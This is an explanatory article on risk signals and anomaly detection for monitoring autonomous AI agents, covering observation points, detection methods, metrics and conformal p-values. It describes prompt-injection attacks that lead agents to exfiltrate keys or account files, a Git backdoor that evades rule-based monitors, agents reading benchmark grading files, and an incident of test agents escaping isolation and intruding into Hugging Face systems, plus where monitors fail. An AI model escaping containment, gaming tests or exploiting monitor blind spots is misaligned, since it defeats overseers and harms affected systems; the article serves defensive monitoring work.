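# Risk signals for monitoring autonomous AI agents: anomaly scores, policy violations, uncertainty and deviation from baselines

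## What is a risk signal, and where in an agent's run can it be observed?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (a system trained on text to produce text) decides what to do next and other software carries out the decision. There is no agreed definition, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), but agents usually plan and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a user's goal. Companies use them to write code, answer customers and automate office work. An agent can update a customer database or make a payment, so its mistakes take effect directly. People cannot watch every step when many agents are running, so operators use monitors, programs that read the records of a run and estimate whether something is going wrong.

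Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles refunds. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order in the shop's database, opens the refund policy, instructs the payment service to return $40 and emails the customer. Each of these four actions is a tool call, meaning that the agent uses outside software to do it. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a cycle in which the agent plans, selects a tool, executes the call and updates the state. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. The ordered record of one run is called its trajectory. For each step, it contains the model's reasoning (where available), the action and the result, such as the order's price and delivery date.

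A risk signal is an observable quantity from an agent's run that bears on how likely or how severe a harm is. An agent that handles payments for a shop, for example, can cause harm in several ways. If the payment service times out, the agent may pay again. It may enter $400 instead of $40. A customer's message may contain hidden instructions to email the shop's customer list to a stranger, an attack known as prompt injection. The number of payment calls on one order is a risk signal that can help detect repeated payments.

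The likelihood of an error is separate from the harm it would do. Another payment call on the same order makes it more likely that something is wrong, whereas the agent's ability to move money only increases the harm from any error. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases the need for monitoring on the stakes of an agent's actions, whether they are reversible, and what the agent's design enables it to do. Its examples of irreversible actions include financial transactions and sent messages, so half of the refund agent's tool calls count as irreversible.

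When a signal passes a set threshold, the monitor raises an alert so that someone will look. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which documents a monitor the company runs on its customers' agents, states that a flag "does not establish" that the agent acted contrary to instructions.

### Four places to observe a run

The agent's own log is the easiest record to obtain, since most agent software already writes the trajectory to disk. It is also the record most likely to contain the agent's reasoning, although some model providers return the reasoning encrypted, so the operator can read only the actions. The larger gap is that the log doesn't show everything an action does. If the refund agent runs a script, the log records the command and the script's printed output, but not the files the script opened or the servers it contacted.

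*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that observes an agent from outside. The tool runs the agent in a small virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every process it starts. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to a server. In one task, the agent had to find the fabricated entries in a bibliography. One step of its trajectory was a short piece of code, and the system record shows that this step connected 35 times to Crossref, a registry of academic publications, to look up seven titles. In the paper's example of an attack on the same task, a planted instruction tells the agent to run a script that uploads the user's private keys to an outside server. In the trajectory, this attack appears as one command that finished without error.

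They then ran 77 tasks from the SkillsBench benchmark three times with each of three models. All three runs passed the benchmark's tests in 88 combinations of task and model, and two of the researchers read the tool's reports on these. They found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of the 88 (18%): the agent had consulted an irrelevant online service, explored the directories around its workspace, or read the files that the benchmark uses for grading. The agent read the grading files in 6 of the 88 (7%), all with deepseek-v4-flash.

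These percentages include a combination if any one of its three runs shows the behaviour, so the share of individual runs with unrelated activity is between 6% and 18%. Deciding which activity is unrelated also takes judgement. One flagged case is the bibliography task, where the agent tried a general web search after Crossref returned no clear match, which many people would call a reasonable next attempt. More importantly, the 18% and the 7% are evidence that a passed test does not guarantee a clean run, but they are not evidence that the log is incomplete, because an agent that opens a grading file with an ordinary shell command leaves that command in its trajectory too. The evidence that the log is incomplete is the 35 connections behind one step and the key upload behind one command.

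Monitoring the operating system and the network shows much more fully what happened on the machine, but not why. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system monitor cannot distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious one. Bühler and colleagues went back to the trajectory whenever the purpose of a run was unclear. System calls also show only what happens on the machine itself, so the kettle refund would appear as a connection to the payment service, without the amount.

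Zheng and colleagues try to join the two accounts. Their tool intercepts the text that passes between the agent and its model and links it to system events. To find the links, it checks which process started which, whether an event followed within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the model's response, and whether a filename, address or command from the response appears in the event. In one test, a web page with a hidden prompt led a coding agent to send the machine's file of user accounts to an outside server. The tool condensed 521 events into 37, and another language model read those and concluded that the actions did not fit the agent's stated goal. The test covered a single attack, so it shows that the method can work but gives no detection rate. The monitoring slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

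A permission system can produce a signal before any harm occurs, because it checks the agent's tool calls before they run. In *RATION* (2026), a design for controlling agents' access, a monitor checks every proposed tool call and its arguments against a policy. It also keeps running totals, so a shop could cap the sum of all refunds in a run as well as the size of each. The monitor blocks any call that breaks an explicit rule. If a call would exceed a softer behavioural threshold, the monitor holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises that threshold by 50% to avoid constant interruptions.

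A permission system misses anything its rules allow. A $40 refund to the wrong customer goes through, and so does a permitted script, whatever it does once it starts. Blocking an action also makes an attack harder to understand because, as Bühler and colleagues note, the steps that depend on that action never execute and so leave no record.

The remaining place to look for a risk signal is the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They might reveal something the agent never writes down, but only whoever runs the model can read them, which excludes a business that rents its model over the internet. Zheng and colleagues add that research on a model's internal reasoning mostly examines the model alone and does not connect that reasoning to its effects on the system.

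One incident shows how uneven the four can be. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in the company's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolation in July 2026 and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents overloaded an internal software service, and the resulting outage prompted the first investigation. An alert about unusual identity-related calls came 15 days later and led to the discovery of the wider intrusion. Yet the agents had described their exploits plainly in their reasoning, and an internal team had noticed some disallowed internet access in late May. The people in charge of the July response did not know how significant that was.

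### Seven kinds of signal

Monitors compute seven kinds of signal from these records. In the table, the unit is what each number measures: one step, one run, or an agent over many runs.

| Signal | Raw data | Unit | How soon available | Chance or cost of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly score | Tool calls, their arguments and order, system calls | Step or run | During the run for a step, at the end for a whole run | Chance |
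| Policy violation | Proposed or completed actions, running totals, the written rules | Step, or run for rules about sequences | Before the action if the permission system checks it, otherwise just after | Chance, with a hint of cost from the rule broken |
| Uncertainty | The model's word probabilities, its stated confidence, or agreement among repeated answers | Step or run | With the step itself, later if the monitor needs repeated answers | Chance |
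| Deviation from a baseline | Counts and rates, such as steps per task or how often the agent picks each tool | Run or agent | Minutes for a sudden burst, days or weeks for drift | Chance |
| Resource spike | Computing time, text processed, calls per minute, money spent | Step, run or agent | Seconds to minutes | Both, since the waste is itself a cost |
| Repeated failures | Error messages and the calls that produced them | Run | After a few failed attempts | Mostly chance |
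| Exposure to a regulated domain | Permissions, types of data, subject of the task | Agent or run | Largely before the run | Cost |

The rows for anomaly scores and deviations from a baseline overlap because both signals compare new behaviour with a reference. They differ mainly in scale. An anomaly score usually concerns one odd observation, while a baseline also helps to find drift, a lasting change in the agent's behaviour. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises operators to collect figures such as reasoning iterations, tool choices and escalation rates for two to four weeks before relying on anomaly detection. *KYA* (2026), a software layer that scores how far to trust an agent, uses a much shorter reference period, comparing the rate of events in the current minute with the rate over the past hour.

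One fault can also set off several signals. Zheng and colleagues watched a research agent repeatedly call a web search tool with the same wrong arguments and get an error each time. Their monitor first detected unusual resource consumption, which the repeated error then explained. Attackers can also cause such consumption deliberately. Dehghantanha lists running up the victim's bills among the goals of attacks on agents.

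How soon a signal arrives depends partly on whether the rule behind it is a prohibition or an obligation, a distinction made by Bühler and colleagues. If the refund agent must never read a private key, a single system call is enough to establish a violation. If the agent must consult the refund policy, the monitor can confirm that it failed to do so only when the run ends. Processing adds further delay. OpenAI's monitor works asynchronously, running alongside the agent without blocking its actions, so an action may already be complete when the monitor identifies a concern.

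Risk signals can also be observed across a group of agents, where each agent might look normal by itself while the joint result is wrong. *SentinelAgent* (2025), a monitor for such groups, collects data on permissions, active tools, resource use and past violations, and distinguishes failures of the whole task from faults in a single agent or tool.

Exposure to a regulated domain, such as medicine or finance, differs from the other signals in the table because an operator can estimate much of it before the agent does anything. The estimate can be based on what IMDA calls the action-space, the range of actions that the agent has permission to take. Partnership on AI places work in regulated high-risk domains under stakes, next to access to sensitive data. Some systems combine this kind of information with the agent's behaviour in a single score. The total in *KYA* is a static score for how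 the agent is set up plus a score for its conduct at runtime, capped at 100. An agent with a risky set-up and a clean record can then have the same total as an agent with a less risky set-up that has tried to gain extra privileges, though the two call for different responses.

### Anomaly detection and misuse detection

The two broad ways to decide which behaviour deserves an alert are anomaly detection, which flags anything outside a definition of normal behaviour, and misuse detection, which flags anything that matches a definition of bad behaviour. They differ most on behaviour that nobody foresaw, which only anomaly detection flags.

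Both come from intrusion detection, the branch of computer security that detects break-ins. In 1980 James P. Anderson outlined tools to help administrators review audit trails, the logs of who had used a computer and which files they had opened. Dorothy Denning's 1987 model turned this review into a general procedure, independent of the type of computer or attack. The system keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour, matches each new audit record to the right profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports any anomalies. Many later misuse and anomaly detectors build on this model.

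The same procedure can easily be applied to the refund agent instead of a user. The profile might hold the usual number and size of refunds per hour, and forty refunds in ten minutes would stand out. A misuse detector for the same agent would look for specific listed events, such as a refund above $100 without approval, two refunds on one order, or customer records in an outgoing email. Agents are harder to monitor with either method because they write new code as they run and can reach the same result in many ways. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a filter that checks only for commands of Git, a program for managing versions of code. The filter misses an agent that does the same job with other commands.

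An anomaly need not be harmful. Bühler and colleagues scored how similar three runs of the bibliography task were, from 0 (no resources in common) to 1 (the same resources in the same proportions). On the commands used, two runs scored 0.67 with each other, while the third scored 0.36 with either. The third run, which made the extra web searches, passed the same tests as the others.

Harmful behavior is also not always anomalous. The task came with 14 guidance files on checking citations, but none of the three runs used more than two of them or followed the prescribed procedure. A detector that used these runs as its baseline would treat ignoring the guidance as normal. Similarly, a refund agent that has misread the returns policy since its first day has a stable profile, and an agent's trajectory looks normal when a fraudster requests a typical $40 refund.

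### Measuring how well a monitor works

The same few numbers describe either kind of monitor, and another experiment by Bühler and colleagues provides counts to illustrate them. They hid a different type of attack in the guidance files for each of five tasks. They ran every task five times with the instruction that triggers the attack and five times without it, 50 runs in all. The agent carried out the attack in 18 runs. The other 32 count as good, including seven in which the instruction was present. The monitor was a misuse detector with fixed rules on reading secrets, changing files outside the workspace, running untrusted programs or gaining privileges, and contacting unlisted servers.

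| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Good runs | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Total | 14 | 36 | 50 |

Recall is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, here 14/18 or 78%. The false-positive rate is the share of good runs that it flags, 0/32 or 0%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, 14/14 or 100%. Prevalence is the share of all runs that are bad, 18/50 or 36%.

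Each of these figures depends on how the researchers set up the test. All four missed runs involved the same type of attack, a backdoor that adds a malicious address to the project's Git settings. No rule applies to this change because it stays inside the permitted workspace and involves no outside contact. Recall was 100% on the other four types of attack and zero on the backdoor, so a different mix of attacks would have given a different average. None of the good runs was flagged, but there were only 32 of them, so a true false-positive rate of up to about 9% is compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level. The prevalence of 36% results from the test design, since half the runs contained a planted attack. Where bad runs are much rarer, precision is lower even with the same recall and false-positive rate, unless the false-positive rate is exactly zero.

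Many monitors produce a score instead of a yes or no, so their recall and false-positive rate depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more bad runs but also flags more good ones. AUROC summarises a monitor over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1. AUROC also applies to the yes-or-no alerts in the table. Of the 18 × 32 = 576 pairs of a bad run and a good run, only the bad run has an alert in 14 × 32 = 448, and the other 128 are ties. The AUROC is therefore (448 + 128/2)/576, or about 0.89.

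AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so it is convenient for comparing monitors but does not show how many alerts will be false in daily use. It also depends heavily on what the bad cases are. When Bühler and colleagues tested their similarity scale, sets of runs from one task scored higher than sets mixed with runs from another task in 92.2% of comparisons, in effect an AUROC of about 0.92. But for each task they had picked the other task whose guidance was least like it, and it is easier to tell a bibliography check from an unrelated job than to notice that a bibliography check has gone slightly wrong.

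## How do anomaly detection methods turn behaviour into a score?

Before an anomaly detector can score a run, someone has to reduce the trajectory to numbers or symbols, called features. The detector compares these with the features of a reference set and returns a score. If the features leave out the difference between a good run and a bad one, no detection method can recover it.

### Turning a run into data

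Counts and rates are the simplest features. For the refund agent, they might include the number of tool calls, the dollars refunded, the number of errors and the number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The kettle run could become the list (4, 40, 0, 3000). This list is a vector, which represents the run as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Counts are easy to collect and to explain to whoever receives the alert. But they leave out the order of actions, so a run in which the agent pays before opening the refund policy has the same counts as the usual run.

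A sequence of tool names shows the order in which an agent called its tools, such as looking up a purchase, opening the refund policy, issuing the refund and sending an email. A detector that used only this sequence would miss a refund of $400 instead of $40, because the agent calls the same tools in the same order either way. *TraceAegis* (2025), a detector for agents, also uses the input and output of each call. A network gateway can record the sequence, inputs and outputs without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

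The monitor can use text embeddings to include what the agent reads and writes. An embedding is a vector that a trained model computes from a passage, such that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) built metadata features and content features from the same tool calls. The metadata features were the tool used, the length of the response and a number computed from the arguments that identifies them without describing them. The content features were 768 numbers per call, half from an embedding of the arguments and half from an embedding of the response. Detectors reached an AUROC of about 0.64 with metadata and above 0.89 with content. The attacks in the main dataset altered the tools' inputs or outputs, which favours content features. Counts alone would reveal other problems, such as an agent paying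 five times. Zavrak also cut each text to 512 characters, so an instruction hidden further down a long web page would not affect the features.

Each embedding describes a single step, but many detectors need one fixed-length vector for the whole run. The step embeddings can be averaged, but if one step in twenty is odd, the average moves only a twentieth as far as that step did. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports this problem. Three standard detectors applied to averaged embeddings all had an F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall, at best 1) below 0.70.

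The alternative is to score every step. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes each step with 43 numbers: 32 for the text, four for the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and seven for the action, including its delay and whether it returned an error.

The score also depends on the units of the features. Runs use thousands of tokens but rarely have more than five errors, so a distance between two runs calculated from the raw counts would depend almost entirely on tokens. Monitors usually rescale the features first to prevent this.

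### What counts as an anomaly

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as a point x where the probability density of normal behaviour, p⁺(x), is at or below a small threshold τ. Nobody knows the true p⁺ for an agent, so each method substitutes something it can compute from past runs.

The definition is only useful if normal behaviour concentrates in a fairly small region, which Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption. A refund agent's behaviour probably satisfies it. A general assistant that both writes code and books flights has a much larger normal region, so a bad run can more easily fall inside it.

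*Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a survey of the field, distinguishes three types of anomaly:

- A **point anomaly** is a single observation that is odd compared with all the others, such as a $5,000 refund from a shop that sells nothing above $900.
- A **contextual anomaly** is odd only in its context. A $400 refund is ordinary for a washing machine and wrong for a $40 kettle.
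- A **collective anomaly** is a group of observations that are odd together, though each would be normal alone. The refund agent reads customer records and sends emails every day, but reading 300 records and then emailing an unknown address may be a data leak.

Good features can turn the harder types into point anomalies. If the monitor divides each refund by the price of the item, the washing machine refund has a value of 1 and the kettle refund has a value of 10. Counting the records read before an email would do the same for the leak. But someone has to think of these features in advance, which makes anomaly detection somewhat less appealing as a way to catch problems nobody foresaw.

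Ruff and colleagues also distinguish low-level anomalies from semantic ones, which differ in meaning. A photo of a cat can be closer, pixel by pixel, to a photo of a dog than to another photo of a cat. Similarly, an email that says "We have refunded your order" shares nearly all its characters with one that says "We have not refunded your order". Dubey's text features come from three-character fragments, so they would place these two emails close together.

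Methods also differ in the examples they need. Supervised methods, including Zavrak's, learn from labelled examples of both good and bad runs. Semi-supervised methods, as Chandola and colleagues define them, need only runs known to be normal. Unsupervised methods take unlabelled runs and assume that anomalies are rare among them. Most of the methods below are semi-supervised or unsupervised, because operators have many ordinary runs and few bad ones.

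### Distance from the average

The z-score measures how far one feature lies from its average, in standard deviations:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the value for the new run, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reference runs. If the refund agent makes 4 tool calls on average with a standard deviation of 1, a run with 7 calls has z = 3.

A common threshold for the z-score is 3 in either direction. If the feature follows a bell curve, only 0.27% of normal runs fall outside it. Counts of calls and errors seldom follow a bell curve, and without that assumption the share can be as high as 1/9, or about 11%. The z-score needs very little data, but a single extreme run in the reference set can distort it. Suppose 99 runs have a mean of 4 calls and a standard deviation of 1. Adding one faulty run with 104 calls raises the mean to 5 and the standard deviation to 10. A new run with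 30 calls then scores 2.5 instead of 26, and the monitor raises no alert.

Separate z-scores also miss odd combinations of ordinary values, which the Mahalanobis distance can detect. It measures the distance from the average while taking account of how the features usually vary together:

D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Now x and μ are vectors with one entry per feature, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of features varies together. For two features with z-scores z₁ and z₂ and correlation ρ, the formula becomes

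D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the refund agent's tool calls and tokens have a correlation of 0.9, since each call usually adds text. Calls average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and tokens average 3,000 with a standard deviation of 500. One run has 6 calls and 4,000 tokens, so both z-scores are +2. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is D² = (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 4.21, so D is about 2.05. Another run has 6 calls but only 2,000 tokens, so its z-scores are +2 and −2. Its D² is (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80, so D is about 8.9. No single value is extreme in either run, but the second run scores higher because its token count is low when its number of calls is high, contrary to the usual correlation.

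The gap arises because runs with 6 calls usually contain plenty of text. With a correlation of 0.9, a run at +2 on calls should be near +1.8 on tokens, give or take 0.44. The first run is 0.2 away from that value and the second is 3.8 away, nearly nine times the usual spread. If both features followed bell curves, about 12% of normal runs would be at least as far out as the first run, and practically none as far out as the second. Six calls with very little text might mean the agent sent the same short payment instruction three times.

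The Mahalanobis distance assumes that normal runs form one oval cloud around their average. If the agent handles quick refunds and long disputes, the average falls between the two groups, and a strange run that belongs to neither can get a distance near zero. The distance also needs many reference runs to estimate its covariance matrix, which has 946 separate entries for Dubey's 43 features and would have 295,296 for Zavrak's 768. If there are fewer runs than features, the matrix has no inverse and the formula doesn't work unless it is simplified.

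### Isolation forest

Isolation forest works without an average or a distance. It cuts the data at random and counts how many cuts it takes to separate each run from the rest. Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, set out the steps:

1. Draw a random sample of runs.
2. Choose a feature at random, then a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum in the sample.
3. Split the runs into those below the value and those above it.
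4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 within each part until every run is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.
5. Build many such trees and average the number of splits on the way to each run, called its path length.

An unusual run tends to have a short path. Take five runs with 3, 4, 5, 6 and 20 tool calls. The first cut falls between 3 and 20, and with probability 14/17 it lands between 6 and 20, which isolates the run with 20 calls. For a single feature, Szalai and Horváth give an exact formula for the average path over infinitely many trees. The average is 1.19 splits for the run with 20 calls and 3.43 for the run with 5.

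The method then converts the average path length E[h(x)] into a score between 0 and 1:

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n)), where c(n) = 2H(n−1) − 2(n−1)/n

Here n is the number of runs in each tree's sample and H(m) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. c(n) is a typical path length for a tree of that size, so a run with a path of that length scores 0.5. With five runs, c(n) is 2.57, so the run with 20 calls scores 0.73 and the run with 5 calls scores 0.40.

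Isolation forest assumes that anomalies are rare and different from the other data. It is fast, needs no labels, and doesn't require the data to follow a bell curve. *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* (Pelletier, 2024) proves that it detects geometrically isolated points effectively, but notes that its statistical properties were otherwise little understood. Isolation forest does worse when the bad runs resemble each other. If one attack affects 200 runs in the same way, they form a dense group that takes many cuts to separate. Building each tree from a small sample of runs reduces this problem, because each sample then contains only a few of the 200.

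An isolation forest can also miss odd combinations of features, because each cut uses only one feature. *Extended Isolation Forest* (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018) demonstrates this with two clusters of points, one around (0, 10) and the other around (10, 0). The cuts concentrate at the values where the clusters lie and extend across the whole space. This produces "ghost" clusters around (0, 0) and (10, 10), where anomaly scores are low even though there is no data. Suppose some of an agent's jobs involve about ten database reads and no emails, and others about ten emails and no reads. A run with ten of each could be a data leak, but it falls in a ghost cluster and may look normal. The extended method removes the ghost clusters by cutting at random angles, so that each cut uses several features together.

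### Boundaries and reconstruction

One-class classification draws a boundary around the normal runs and flags whatever falls outside. In one version, Support Vector Data Description, the boundary is the smallest sphere that holds most of the reference runs. The method chooses a centre c and a radius R to minimise

R² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ

where n is the number of reference runs and ξᵢ is the amount by which run i's squared distance from the centre exceeds R², or zero if the run is inside. The operator sets ν, the largest share of reference runs that may end up outside. The score of a new run is ‖φ(x) − c‖² − R², which is positive outside the sphere. The function φ transforms the features first, so a sphere in the transformed space can be a curved boundary in the original one, or even two separate islands. That would handle the agent with quick refunds and long disputes.

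The method assumes that the reference runs cover the whole range of normal behaviour. Someone also has to choose ν and φ, usually without bad runs to test the choice on. A loose boundary lets bad runs in, and a tight one excludes rare kinds of good runs.

Reconstruction methods compress each run to fewer numbers and then try to rebuild it. They learn the compression from normal runs, so a run that breaks the usual patterns should come back with larger errors. In principal component analysis (PCA), the oldest of these methods, the compression keeps only the directions in which normal runs vary most:

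x̂ = μ + VVᵀ(x − μ), with score ‖x − x̂‖²

The columns of V are the directions kept, and x̂ is the rebuilt run. An autoencoder does the same with a neural network, which can learn curved patterns but needs more data.

For the refund agent's z-scores for calls and tokens, the main direction is the diagonal where both rise together. If PCA keeps only that direction, it rebuilds the run at (+2, +2) perfectly but rebuilds the run at (+2, −2) as (0, 0), with a squared error of 8. The weakness is that any run on the diagonal has zero error, however far it is from the average, as the third run in the table shows.

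| Run | Largest z-score | Mahalanobis distance | Squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 calls, 4,000 tokens (+2, +2) | 2 | 2.05 | 0 |
| 6 calls, 2,000 tokens (+2, −2) | 2 | 8.94 | 8 |
| 14 calls, 8,000 tokens (+10, +10) | 10 | 10.26 | 0 |

An agent stuck in a loop may well produce a run like the third, with far too many calls and a matching amount of text. A simple z-score would catch this run, but reconstruction error would miss it. PCA assumes that normal runs lie close to a flat surface in the feature space, and reconstruction error measures only the distance from that surface, which is small for this run.

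### Scoring a sequence

None of these methods uses the order of the steps unless the features encode it. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) introduced the classic method for sequences, using the system calls of ordinary programs. The method records which calls follow each call within a short window in normal traces, then counts the pairs in a new trace that never occurred in the normal ones.

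The same procedure works on the refund agent's tool calls. With a window that looks two steps ahead, the usual run gives this database:

| Tool call | One step later | Two steps later |
|---|---|---|
| Look up order | Open policy | Pay |
| Open policy | Pay | Email |
| Pay | Email | (none) |

Suppose the agent skips the policy and pays twice, so its trace is "look up order", "pay", "pay", "email". Three pairs are missing from the database: "pay" one step after "look up order", "pay" one step after "pay", and "email" two steps after "pay". For a trace of L calls and a window that looks k steps ahead, the largest possible number of mismatches is k(L − (k + 1)/2). Here that is 2 × (4 − 1.5) = 5, so the score is 3/5, or 60%. In Forrest and colleagues' example, changing one call in a trace of eight causes 4 mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%.

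They tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. To build the database, they sent 112 messages that covered as many normal variations as possible. These produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct entries with windows of six calls, so sendmail's normal behaviour was very repetitive. Successful attacks had mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2%. A forwarding loop, in which two mail accounts send a message back and forth, is not an attack but had a rate of 1.8%. That is six times the rate of the lowest-scoring attack, so a higher score did not mean a more harmful event.

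Forrest and colleagues expected the order of calls to be stable because most programs have fixed code that makes calls at fixed places. This reasoning does not apply to an agent, whose next action comes from a language model. A refund agent may still be repetitive enough in practice, but a coding agent may not be. Even the three successful runs of the bibliography task that Bühler and colleagues compared used noticeably different commands.

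The database must cover all legitimate variations, since any missing one causes false alarms. In a 1998 follow-up, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji collected normal behaviour from live use as well as from artificial tests. Because the method ignores arguments and timing, Forrest and colleagues expected it to miss attacks that leave the order of calls unchanged, such as logging in with someone else's password. The method also misses the refund agent's $400 mistake, which has a mismatch rate of zero.

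Later methods replace the yes-or-no database with a probability. A model learns to predict the next action from the previous ones, and the score is the surprise at what the agent actually does:

surprise = −ln p(action | previous steps)

*CENTRY* (2026), a design for monitoring AI systems, gives the example of a system that is asked whether two medicines are safe together. The system usually answers cautiously, for instance by citing a source or recommending a clinician, so the monitor assigns a probability of 0.96 to a cautious answer and 0.04 to a confident one without sources. If the system gives the confident answer, the surprise is −ln 0.04 = 3.219. This exceeds the threshold of 2.50, so the monitor flags the answer without needing to check whether it is medically correct.

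A surprise threshold of 2.50 flags every action with a predicted probability below about 8%. That works when there are two possible responses, but it fails for an agent that often has many reasonable options. If 20 actions are equally likely, each has a probability of 5% and a surprise of 3.0, so the monitor would flag all of them. Comparing an action's surprise with the usual level at that kind of step would be better.

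Researchers have adapted several prediction methods from the analysis of computer logs. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns of agent failures during a run, uses two of them, DeepLog and LogBERT, for comparison. DeepLog predicts the next event, and LogBERT hides some events and predicts them from the rest. Dubey's monitor predicts the next step's vector of 43 features. It divides the error in each feature by that feature's usual error, squares the result and keeps the largest, so that a big error in one feature is not averaged out by the others.

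Prediction-based methods need enough normal runs for training, and they rely on bad actions being hard to predict. This can fail when an agent goes wrong gradually because, as Dubey points out, each step of a slow drift is predictable from the one before. His monitor therefore adds up small prediction errors over many steps.

### From a score to a p-value

All these scores have different scales. A Mahalanobis distance of 8.9, an isolation score of 0.73 and a surprise of 3.2 cannot be compared, and none of them tells an operator how many false alarms to expect. Conformal p-values solve both problems by replacing the score with its rank among normal runs. The procedure has three steps, which Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe as follows. Divide the normal runs into two sets, and fit the detector on the first. Use it to score the second,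 called the calibration set. Then score the new run and compute

p = (1 + number of calibration runs that score at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration runs)

If 4 of 999 calibration runs score at least as high as the new run, the new run's p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. The added 1s count the new run itself, so the p-value can never be zero.

If the new run is normal, it is one more member of a group of 1,000 and is equally likely to take any rank, so its chance of landing in the top five is 5 in 1,000. A monitor that raises an alert whenever p ≤ 0.005 therefore has an expected false-positive rate of at most 0.5%. This holds for any scoring method, though a poor one catches few bad runs. The chance that the run is good also depends on how rare bad runs are, so p doesn't measure it.

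The size of the calibration set limits how small p can be. With 99 normal runs, p cannot go below 0.01, even for a run that pays out the shop's entire balance. This limit matters more when an operator uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the usual way to control the share of false alerts among all alerts. The procedure sorts the day's m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k runs, where α is the share of false alerts the operator accepts. With 1,000 runs a day and α = 10%, a run needs p ≤ 0.0001 to be flagged alone. But 999 calibration runs cannot give a p-value below 0.001, so the procedure flags either at least ten runs or none. To catch a single bad run in a day, the shop needs at least 9,999 calibration runs.

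The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that an operator with an "unlucky" set can have too many false alarms on every later batch. With 999 calibration runs and a threshold of 0.005, the true false-positive rate is between about 0.16% and 1.0% for 95% of possible sets. Bates and colleagues offer a correction that holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but it catches fewer anomalies.

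The argument about ranks assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration runs and a new normal run would not change their joint probability. This assumption can easily fail for agents, because the provider may update the model, the shop may add a tool, or the agent may keep notes that change how it handles later customers. Good runs then get higher scores than the calibration runs did, and false alarms increase. Dubey calibrated a monitor on agents that used one language model and applied it to agents that used another, with the same tasks and tools. The monitor raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs, and its AUROC fell to 0.527, close to guessing. Recalibrating it on the second model raised its AUROC to 0.885.

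Steps within one run are not exchangeable with steps from other runs either, since they share a task and each depends on the last, so it matters what the guarantee covers. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which applies conformal methods to the individual fields of a tool call, requires exchangeable fields and gives its guarantee for fields, not for whole runs. Even a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate per step will raise at least one alert in about 18% of good 20-step runs, if the steps are independent. Dubey avoids this by taking the highest score from each healthy run and setting the threshold so that only a chosen share of those runs exceed it.

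A weighted p-value can correct for some changes. If disputes increase from 10% to 30% of the refund agent's work but the agent handles each dispute as before, the monitor can give each calibration run about a dispute a weight of 3 and every other run a weight of 0.78 (70/90). Hennhöfer and colleagues stress that this requires overlap between the old and new data. If the agent starts to handle insurance claims and no calibration run contains one, reweighting cannot correct for the change.

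An operator can partly check exchangeability by looking at the p-values. While it holds, they should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a surplus of small values suggests that behaviour has changed. However, an even spread does not guarantee that behaviour is unchanged. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs cases in which the data change drastically but the p-values remain perfectly even, although the score was the best possible one for the old data.

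## How well do anomaly detectors work on agents when failures and attacks are rare?

Most published detectors of bad agent runs have F1 scores between 0.8 and 0.97. These scores usually come from test sets in which about half the runs are bad, whereas a deployed refund agent might go seriously wrong in one run in a thousand. At that rate, a detector's precision can be far lower than in the tests.

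### Detectors tested on balanced data

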